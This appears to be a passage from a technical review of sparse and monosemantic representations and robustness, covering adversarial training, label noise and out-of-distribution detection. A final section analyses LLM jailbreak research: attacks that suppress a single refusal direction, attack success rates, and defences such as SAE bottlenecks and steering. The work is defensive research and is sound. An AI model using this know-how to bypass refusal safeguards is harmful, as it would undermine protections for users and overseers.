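Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with perturbations limited to 8/255 raised a ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 46%, whether training started from random weights or from an ordinary trained network. In the second case, most units' weights stayed similar. In another experiment, they kept the early layers of a robust network fixed and retrained only the later ones on clean images. Accuracy under attack was again 0%, so ordinary training can create the weakness in the later layers alone.

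They also tried to rebuild images as sparse combinations of the patterns that a network's units detect. This took fewer patterns with a robust network than with an ordinary one. Attacks on the ordinary network were dense combinations of the robust network's patterns, as the theory predicts, while attacks on the robust network were sparser and looked more like real images.

Purification could help explain why SAEs reconstruct robust networks more accurately, even if the number of overlapping features stays the same. It may not explain the whole difference, because in the theory the mixtures have very little effect on ordinary images. Deep networks may also lose some features and purify the rest.

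### Readable features in robust networks

Researchers noticed early that robust networks are easier to interpret in some ways. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) showed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow visible image features, such as the outlines of objects, much more closely than those of ordinary networks do.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar difference in the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. They adjusted the pixels of one image until its activations in that layer matched those of a second, unrelated image. With an ordinary network, a tiny adjustment was enough, and the first image still looked the same. With a robust network, the first image had to change a great deal and came to resemble the second. Images with similar codes in the robust network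 therefore tend to look similar to people, even when the images belong to classes the network never saw in training.

Engstrom and colleagues also generated images that activate a single unit in this layer as strongly as possible. Ordinary networks produced mostly meaningless patterns, while robust networks produced recognisable features, with the same feature appearing for a given unit whatever the starting image.

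Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would be easier to interpret because robustness requires less superposition. But purification would also make the images clearer, by removing dense mixtures that add visually meaningless detail to whatever a unit detects. The increases in feature count also make it unlikely that robust networks are more readable only because they contain less. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may instead give networks richer features that are meaningful to people, replacing shortcuts that are not.

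The generated images are weaker evidence about single units than they seem. The procedure follows the gradient from the unit back to the pixels, and adversarial training makes these gradients more meaningful to people, so the images could improve even if the unit still responded to several unrelated things. Engstrom and colleagues checked that the same features appear in the real images that activate each unit most. However, Shi and colleagues cite a study that found coherent themes in such top images about as often for random directions as for trained units. In a stricter test, people would predict how strongly a unit responds to new images, including ones that activate it only moderately.

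### Fine-tuned vision transformers

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the least change of these studies. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer for image classification on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but blur and noise are corruptions, not adversarial examples. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy or clean images.

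Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the transformer's second-to-last layer and compared the latents active on each clean image with those active on its blurred version. The similarity between the two sets was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. It should have risen if fine-tuning had made this layer less sensitive to blur. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain may not depend on a fundamental change in the network's features.

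The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. The similarity compares two images within one network, so it could stay the same even if fine-tuning had replaced many of the features. It does not count features or measure how much they overlap. It also covers the parts of the code that represent image patches, but the classifier uses a separate summary vector, which may have changed more. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned networks reached the correct class at an earlier layer than the original.

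## Shifted, noisy and unfamiliar data

Data can cause a network to make errors even without an attacker. Some training labels may be wrong, the training set may be small, or later inputs may be noisier, less familiar or harder than the training examples. Wrong labels damage what the network learns, even if every later input is clean, while a changed input can disrupt the code of a perfectly trained network. A code that protects against wrong labels may therefore do little against changed inputs, and vice versa.

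Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, claim that monosemantic features protect against both. They start from contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. The method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar codes and to give other images different ones. In non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), the codes first pass through a ReLU. If $f_+(x)$ is the resulting code of one copy, $x^+$ is the other copy and $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ are other images, the loss is the average of

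$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^+)\right)}{\exp\left(f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x^+)\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \exp\left(f_+(x)\cdot f_+(x_i^-)\right)}$$

This is low when the copies' codes have a large dot product with each other and small ones with the codes of other images.

Ordinary contrastive training does not push features to line up with units, because rotating all the codes leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, the codes (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a car have a dot product of zero, although both units respond to both images. The ReLU prevents negative entries, so two codes can have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active on both images, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training therefore favours units that respond only to similar images.

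As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the codes of an ordinary contrastive network, with 256 of its 2,048 latents active at a time. In both cases, they then froze the code and trained a linear classifier on it.

The monosemanticity score is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it was 1.0% for ordinary codes, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for NCL. A unit that is active on every image would score exactly 1%, so the ordinary score may only reflect that units without a ReLU are almost never exactly zero. Even for NCL, about seven in eight of the images that activate a unit come from outside its most common class, so the units are far from having one class each, though they may respond to a concept that several classes share.

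### Wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced part of the classifier's training labels with random wrong ones and tested it on correctly labelled images. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, from the 2024 version of *Beyond Interpretability*:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary code | SAE code | NCL code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
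| 80% | 48.9 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

The three codes are nearly equal with clean labels, but when 90% of labels are wrong, the SAE gains 11.5 points and NCL gains 13.7. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the SAE gains only 3.4 points and NCL 9.2 at the same noise level.

A classifier can learn from such labels because the errors are spread out. If 90% of the labels are wrong and 99 wrong classes share them equally, each wrong class has about 0.9% of the labels and the correct class has 10%, which is eleven times as many. The classifier can recover the correct label if it follows this overall pattern, but it memorises the errors if it fits individual images.

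The networks that produced the codes were trained without labels, so wrong labels could not have damaged the codes. The experiment measures how easily a linear classifier memorises errors when trained on each code. A sparse code might make this harder whether or not its units are monosemantic. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, transformers limited to their 128 largest activations were also more robust to random labels, although nobody had trained their units to be monosemantic. Two controls would help separate the explanations: a sparse code with randomly chosen directions, and a classifier on the ordinary code with a stronger penalty on large weights.

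Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that monosemanticity itself helps. They trained a network with 90% wrong labels, then looked at the most active unit for each test image. On ImageNet-100, that unit's monosemanticity score averaged 22.5 for correctly classified images and 14.9 for misclassified ones. But distinctive classes may be easier to classify and also produce more class-specific units. Accuracy was highest for boathouses and lowest for jeans, which can appear in photographs of many other things.

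### Changed inputs and small training sets

For changed inputs, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on clean ImageNet-100 images with correct labels and altered only the test images. The table again shows accuracy in percent:

| Test images | Ordinary code | SAE code | NCL code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Strongest uniform noise | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
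| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Images in altered styles | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Common corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The gains are consistent but much smaller than those for wrong labels. The SAE adds less than 2 points in every case, and NCL adds between 1 and 4.5. The SAE's small gains are understandable, because it receives its input from the ordinary network and cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed there.

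The direction of the effect seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks handled corruption better when their units were less class-selective. However, Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout networks trained with labels, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the final code of networks trained without labels. *Beyond Interpretability* reports no experiments with adversarial examples in its main text, so its claim of general robustness does not extend to attacks.

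Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images, with or without a ReLU just before the classifier. With 10% of the training images, the ReLU lowered accuracy on those images from 88.5% to 83.6% but raised it on new ones from 49.2% to 52.9%, a sign of less overfitting. With all the training images, it raised accuracy on new ones by only half a percentage point. The ReLU helped more when labels were wrong, raising accuracy from 15.3% to 28.3% at the highest noise rate.

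### Sparse fine-tuning of a language model

Fine-tuning a safety-trained chatbot for a new task can weaken its safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a sparse form of fine-tuning would do less damage. They adapted LoRA, a common method that keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. Their version, MonoLoRA, adds a ReLU, written $\sigma$, at three points:

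$$y_{\text{LoRA}} = W_0x + ABx, \qquad y_{\text{MonoLoRA}} = W_0x + \sigma(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x)))$$

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat either to judge the sentiment of reviews or to follow general instructions. They then gave the model prompts from a safety dataset and had two other models score its replies, with lower scores for less harmful ones.

| Task | Scoring model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
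|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | ShieldGemma | 4.83 | 7.90 | 3.53 |
| Reviews | Beavertails | 20.90 | 20.60 | 20.00 |
| Instructions | ShieldGemma | 4.83 | 6.12 | 6.04 |
| Instructions | Beavertails | 20.90 | 23.80 | 22.60 |

MonoLoRA was also slightly better at both tasks. Its safety advantage is large in only one of the four comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. They used the share of zeros in the added module, between 37% and 46%, as a stand-in for monosemanticity, so the test does not show that the features were easier to interpret. The outermost ReLU also lets the correction raise an output but never lower it, and this restriction alone might preserve more of the original model's behaviour.

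### A toy theory of label noise

To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, compressing 40 features into 20 dimensions and training a classifier to identify the largest feature. On clean data, the classifier was less accurate with a code of 20 separate features than with one that used superposition (50% against 58%), because the separate code had dropped half of the features. But the separate code gave higher accuracy when 90% of the labels were wrong (31% against 26%) and when the inputs were noisy (19% against 16%).

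Their mathematical argument uses only two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if $x_1 > x_2$. The monosemantic code is $x_1$, and the polysemantic code is $x_1 - x_2$. They rate each code by

$$J = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the code's means for the two labels and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations. With correct labels, $J$ is 6.2 for the monosemantic code and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. They prove that $J$ falls more slowly for the monosemantic code as labels become noisier, and that this code has the higher $J$ once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

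The proof does not support the conclusion that the monosemantic code is better for classification. The label is 1 exactly when $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, so thresholding this difference at zero classifies every input correctly. Zero remains the best threshold as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The best threshold on $x_1$ alone is right only about 77% of the time.

The measure $J$ also depends on the scale of the code. Doubling a code doubles the gap between the means but quadruples the product of the standard deviations, so $J$ halves even though the classes are just as easy to separate. If the gap is divided by the square root of $\sigma_0\sigma_1$ instead, scale no longer matters, and $x_1 - x_2$ scores higher at every noise rate below 50%. The experiment with 40 features is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

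### Stronger baselines in language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no general benefit. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a headline was on the front page, from a model's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on those.

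Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results when they chose the probe that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes did not help when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, the validation labels were unreliable too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average.

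They also changed the test inputs for eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these inputs, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Some relied on irrelevant latents. The latents used by a probe for the phrase "living room" included one for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved the probe's results on the changed inputs.

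The two studies differ in many ways, including the type of data and the number of classes, but the difference in baselines could explain much of their disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned a penalty on the weights of their ordinary probes, which limits memorisation. Zhang and colleagues describe no such tuning for their linear classifiers. If a well-chosen penalty protected Zhang and colleagues' ordinary codes equally well against wrong labels, the SAE would be a convenient way to get that protection, but the protection would not be unique to sparse codes.

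### New combinations of familiar features

Readable codes might also help a network handle new combinations of familiar properties. In a disentangled code, each unit represents one factor, such as colour or shape, and ignores the others. A network with such a code might recognise a green square after seeing only green circles and red squares, because "green" and "square" would activate the same units as before.

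Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by training networks to encode and reconstruct images of simple shapes, leaving certain combinations out of the training images. The networks handled the easiest new combinations but failed on harder ones, and more disentangled codes did not help. A network can thus have separate units for shape and position on familiar images and still encode an unfamiliar combination wrongly.

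Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, tested disentangled codes on images of a robotic setup. The codes helped when the encoder had seen the full range of images but the predictor trained on its code had seen only part of it, because the predictor could ignore units for irrelevant factors. They helped little when the images were unfamiliar to the encoder as well. The experiments on wrong labels resemble the first case, since they too leave the encoder intact and test only what a classifier learns from its code.

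*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs fail to generalise to new combinations. The earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in two dimensions shows how an SAE might fail. The SAE recovered a single feature exactly, but when the first two features occur together, each at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true strengths. A method that searches for the smallest set of strengths that reconstructs the activations would find (1, 1, 0). Both methods use the correct directions, so the error comes entirely from the SAE's one-pass encoder.

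### Harder inputs and sparser states

Instead of changing a model's code, Jin and colleagues observed how it varies between inputs. They studied the last hidden state, the activation vector at the final layer and the final token of the prompt, from which a language model predicts its next token. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes and asked for answers without written-out reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when the models wrote out their reasoning. Besides top-k energy, they used an effective rank for each vector $h$ with $d$ entries:

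$$R = \frac{1}{d}\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}$$

It is 1 for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) and about 0.58 for (3, 1, 1, 1), so a lower value means a sparser state.

The last hidden state became sparser in all four of their comparisons:

- On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, every sparsity measure correlated with the level at more than 0.89 in absolute value.
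- On multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, sparsity rose as they increased the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20.
- When the prompt contained a false statement, such as a wrong term in a definition, the top 5% of coordinates held about 6 percentage points more of the energy than with a true statement.
- On questions with background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, longer texts gave sparser states, almost entirely in the final layers.

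Adding options also lengthens the prompt, so length may account for some of the effect, but it cannot explain every result. In another test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5% of coordinates held 57% of the energy when a related sentence came before the question, and 76% when a single random word did.

The correlation of 0.89 appears to describe averages for the five levels. For single problems, the relationship is much weaker. On 10,000 problems from a larger set, DeepMath-103K, top-10% energy correlated with difficulty at 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in energy. In the eighth layer of the 1.5B model, the correlation was −0.09. The tiny p-values, below $10^{-117}$ for Qwen2.5-7B, reflect the number of problems more than the strength of the relationship.

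### How familiar inputs might acquire dense codes

Jin and colleagues propose that a model develops dense codes for inputs it has mastered, while its codes for unfamiliar inputs remain sparse. To test this, they trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts, some of which were generated from others by rules. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. They tested the models on facts from the training set and on two groups of facts that the models could only deduce.

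In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, states were very slightly sparser on harder groups. After 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on the three groups was 83%, 63% and 34%, and its top-5% energy was 30.0%, 30.2% and 30.6%. Smaller models showed no consistent order. In a long vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers, the top 5% of entries would hold about 28% of the energy, so even the sparsest of these states were not very sparse.

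Sparsity also changed during training. On a fixed set of training examples, top-5% energy rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. By step 5,000, energy had fallen to 27.8% and accuracy was about 75%. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model first selecting useful features and then spreading information over more coordinates.

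Their mathematical theory attributes the early phase to weight decay. If $N$ is the average absolute activation over the training examples, they derive a limit on its rate of change of the form

$$\frac{dN}{dt} \le -\lambda(N - \varepsilon) + B$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $B$ bounds all other influences. When $N$ is large, the right side is negative and activations must shrink. But the toy models used no weight decay. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula says only that $N$ cannot grow faster than $B$, and predicts no decline.

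The theory has two further gaps. First, shrinking every activation equally lowers $N$ without making the code sparser. Second, in the theory, the later growth of $N$ comes from examples the model still gets wrong, whereas the proposed account is about examples it has mastered. The training curves support the two phases in this one setting, but their cause is still unknown.

### Difficulty, shift and cause

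The title of *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* refers to distribution shift, but the current version, from September 2026, mainly measures difficulty. A hard competition problem is not always unfamiliar, since the model may have trained on thousands like it, and an easy sum may be unfamiliar if it is written in unusual notation. The paper's tests with random words and false statements are closer to a real shift than those with harder mathematics problems.

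On MATH-500, difficulty levels with sparser last hidden states had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.915 between accuracy and top-10% energy. This correlation across inputs does not predict how making a model sparser would affect its accuracy. Sparsity might cause the errors, help the model cope with difficult inputs, or accompany difficulty without affecting the answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that training for sparsity could improve robustness, but they did not try it. An experimenter could fine-tune copies of one model to have denser or sparser last hidden states and compare their accuracy on the same easy and hard problems.

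They tested only one practical use, which does not change the model. They chose worked examples for the prompt whose sparsity matched that of the new question. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% using an existing selection method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Sparsity may help to detect unfamiliar inputs, even if it does not help a model handle them correctly. The model can then decline to answer or pass the input to a person. Several detectors for image classifiers remove or limit activity near the output. ReAct (2021) caps unusually large activations, DICE (2022) keeps only the weights that contribute most to each class, and ASH (2023) sets most of an input's late activations to zero. The classifier's output scores then separate familiar from unfamiliar images more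 clearly.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAE latents instead. They train an SAE on each of several layers of a finished classifier and store the average latent vector $\mu_{c,l}$ for each class $c$ and layer $l$. For a new image with latents $z_l$ and predicted class $\hat{c}$, the score is the average cosine similarity over the set of layers $L$:

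$$S = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat{c},l}\|}$$

A low score means the image does not activate the features that usually accompany the predicted class, so the detector flags it as unfamiliar.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. On images outside the ImageNet classes, the SAE detector averaged 92.4% with a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. With a ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.3 points. Most of the unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits, were easy to recognise as unfamiliar. On the hardest set, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet, the detector reached 72.6% with the transformer and 64.3% with the ResNet-50. A simple method based on the largest logit reached 72.5% with the ResNet-50.

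The gains do not seem to come from greater sparsity. Detection improved as Karmacharya and colleagues allowed more latents to be active, levelling off only at about 448 active latents. Using several layers helped on all the test sets, and a method that compares raw activations with those of stored images also improved when it used more layers.

Detecting a change in the data and coping with it can require opposite properties. To classify a dog correctly in fog, a network should give it nearly the same code as a dog in clear weather, but detecting the fog requires the two codes to differ. Karmacharya and colleagues found both properties in different layers of the same transformer. In the final layer, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones. In layers 4 and 7, the two were easier to tell apart, and the corrupted images formed clusters by type of corruption. The detector leaves the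 classifier's weights unchanged, so it can warn that a prediction may be wrong but cannot make it more accurate.

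## Language models under jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak leaves a language model's abilities intact and only has to stop the model from refusing. Its success may therefore depend on how the model represents harmful requests and how many parts of the model turn that representation into a refusal.

Transformer language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep an activation vector for each one. Besides the blocks of units described earlier, every layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's vector. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Because the heads' outputs are summed, researchers can estimate how much each head contributes along any direction in activation space.

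According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that suppressing a single direction in models' activations made them answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A defender could make that direction harder for attacks to reach by changing how a whole layer encodes information, or could train the model to refuse in more than one way.

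### A sparse bottleneck in one layer

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal tried to protect six models by inserting a ready-made sparse autoencoder (SAE) into one middle layer of each, without changing the models' weights. Later layers then received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The researchers used about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and compared plain requests with attacks optimised against the model either with or without the SAE.

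When they attacked each version with prompts optimised against it, the median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for a gradient-based attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for a gradient-free one. The table shows the gradient-based attack's success rate on each model. Its medians, 53.2% and 20.0%, differ slightly from those given above.

| Model | Unmodified, plain request | Unmodified, attack | With SAE, plain request | With SAE, attack carried over | With SAE, attack optimised on it |
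|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The SAE also reduced the success of plain harmful requests, from 30.9% to 16.0% on average, so part of its benefit is not specific to attacks. The gradient-free attack was too weak to be a useful test, because it succeeded 20.4% of the time on the unmodified models, less often than the plain requests did.

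On both Llama models, the attack optimised against the SAE version did worse than no attack and worse than the attack carried over from the unmodified model. This resembles one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Saiyed and colleagues rule out masking because gradients can pass through the SAE. But most latents are zero on any given input, and zero latents can mask the gradient in the same way as silent ReLU units. If an attacker used whichever of the three kinds of prompt worked best on each SAE-equipped model, median success would be 25.0%, less than half of the 53.2% on the unmodified models.

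Saiyed and colleagues also tripled the length of the attack search on 50 requests. The longer search did not help attacks carried over from the unmodified models to the SAE versions. It did help attacks carried over from the SAE versions to the unmodified Llama, raising their success rate from 24% to 64%, so the shorter search had missed many attacks that work. Saiyed and colleagues do not report how the longer search performed against the SAE versions it was optimised on, which is the most relevant test of the defence.

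### Sparsity or lost information?

The best evidence that sparsity itself helps comes from varying the number of active latents in Gemma-2 9B. With 11 active latents, attacks carried over from the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time. Success rose to 3.2% with 36 latents, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%, or from about one successful request to about five.

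These attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time on the unmodified Gemma model, so the SAE with 310 active latents already provided about three quarters of the protection. An SAE with fewer active latents also usually reconstructs the activations less accurately, so the trend may show only that a larger disturbance breaks more attacks. Optimised attacks can be very sensitive to disturbance. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that reduced the success rate of the same gradient-based attack on another model from 94% to 0% by adding random noise to the model's input vectors.

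The effect of depth is also compatible with this explanation, because an error introduced early has more layers in which to grow. In Gemma-2 9B, carried-over attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE in layer 5 and 51.4% with one in layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE in layer 7 stopped all of them, while one in layer 23 gave no protection. Saiyed and colleagues suggest instead that early SAEs act before the attack's features have fully formed. The data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

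Saiyed and colleagues do not report two controls that would help show whether sparsity protects the models. One would replace the SAE with random noise of the same size as its reconstruction error. The other would use a dense bottleneck that keeps just enough principal components to produce an equal error. If either control protected the models as well as the SAE does, sparsity would not be the cause.

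They also report no test of ordinary ability. They describe a trade-off between defence and utility, but measure the loss of utility by responses to plain harmful requests, which cannot show whether a model has become worse at mathematics or at following instructions. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. With or without the SAE, 96% to 97% of replies contained no typical refusal phrases. The models therefore did not refuse noticeably more often, and some of their answers may simply have become less useful.

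Attack texts activated more latents in common with one another than with random texts, with average overlaps of 0.36 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saiyed and colleagues infer that attacks converge on a common set of features, which would explain why they transfer between models. But random texts overlapped with one another almost as much, at 0.33, so this level of overlap may not be specific to attacks.

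### Using an SAE to choose a correction

An SAE can also guide a defence without acting as a bottleneck. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared a model's latents on a harmful request with its latents on the same words inside a jailbreak prompt. They selected latents that changed consistently, then shifted them back towards their usual values while the model wrote its reply. In the notation used earlier, the corrected activations are

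$$\tilde h = D\big(z+\alpha\,(m\odot\Delta)\big)+c+e = h+\alpha D(m\odot\Delta), \qquad e=h-(Dz+c)$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the average change in each latent, $m$ is 1 for the selected latents and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the method adds the reconstruction error $e$ back, its net effect is to add a fixed vector to $h$. The SAE helps to find a good vector, but the finished defence runs without it and leaves the layer's code no sparser than before.

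Assogba and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models, but trained the correction on only five of those kinds. The table gives safety first and utility second, both out of 100. Safety is 100 minus an average harmfulness score, and utility is the average of scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For each of the two steering methods, the table shows the safest setting that lowered none of these three scores by more than 10 points.

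| Defence | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Steering with an SAE | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Dense steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
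| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

Dense steering adds a vector computed from the raw activations. Circuit breakers fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes the model to stay safe when an attacker disturbs its activations directly.

With this loss in performance, SAE steering scored 13 points higher on safety than dense steering on Qwen and about 7 points higher on Llama, but only 3 and 0.4 points higher on the two Gemma models. Simpler or older defences were sometimes better on both scores. A reminder to behave responsibly beat SAE steering on Llama, and latent adversarial training beat it on Qwen. SAE steering mainly harmed instruction following, which fell by 7 to 9 points. At its strongest settings, safety exceeded 98, but fluency fell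 below 20 on every model, leaving the models hardly able to write a sentence.

The researchers also used PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Without a defence, safety scores were between 17 and 22. SAE steering raised them to between 25 and 36 while losing at most 10 points on any utility score, which was better than dense steering but still low. An external filter from OpenAI that screened the model's replies raised them to between 36 and 43. SAE steering could raise safety much further than the filter did, but only by losing much more utility. PAIR does not use the model's weights or gradients, so an attacker with full knowledge of the added vector might do better.

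Assogba and colleagues also compared 13 SAEs of different sparsity at the same layer and found no consistent relationship between sparsity and the trade-off between safety and utility. In the bottleneck experiments, however, sparser SAEs stopped more attacks. This difference would make sense if much of the protection in the bottleneck experiments came from lost information, because SAE steering restores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The evidence for this explanation is only indirect, since the two studies measured different things.

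In Llama, the 25 highest-ranked latents all became less active when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and only six remained active. Their automatic descriptions ranged from freedom of speech to musicians and health drinks, so they do not explain what the jailbreaks do. But the pattern suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing signals the model would normally produce.

### Several refusal directions but no backup

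If a jailbreak can succeed by suppressing one signal, a model with several should be safer. Refusal seems to involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Each cone includes all positive combinations of its directions, and every direction in it controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hateful requests or incomplete ones. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.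 Using SAEs, the researchers found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised ones.

Suppressing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The other directions therefore produce some refusals independently, but they don't replace the safety direction when it is suppressed. Coalson and Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In four models, suppressing one direction was enough to disable safety refusals, and six jailbreaks reduced activity along that direction by up to 83%.

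A function can involve several directions without being redundant. Suppose a harmful request produces three signals of strength 1 and the model refuses if their sum exceeds 2.5. Suppressing any one signal lowers the sum to 2, and the model answers. If the threshold were 0.5, an attacker would have to suppress all three, but one false signal would be enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If each signal arose by mistake in 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the model would refuse about 6% of them.

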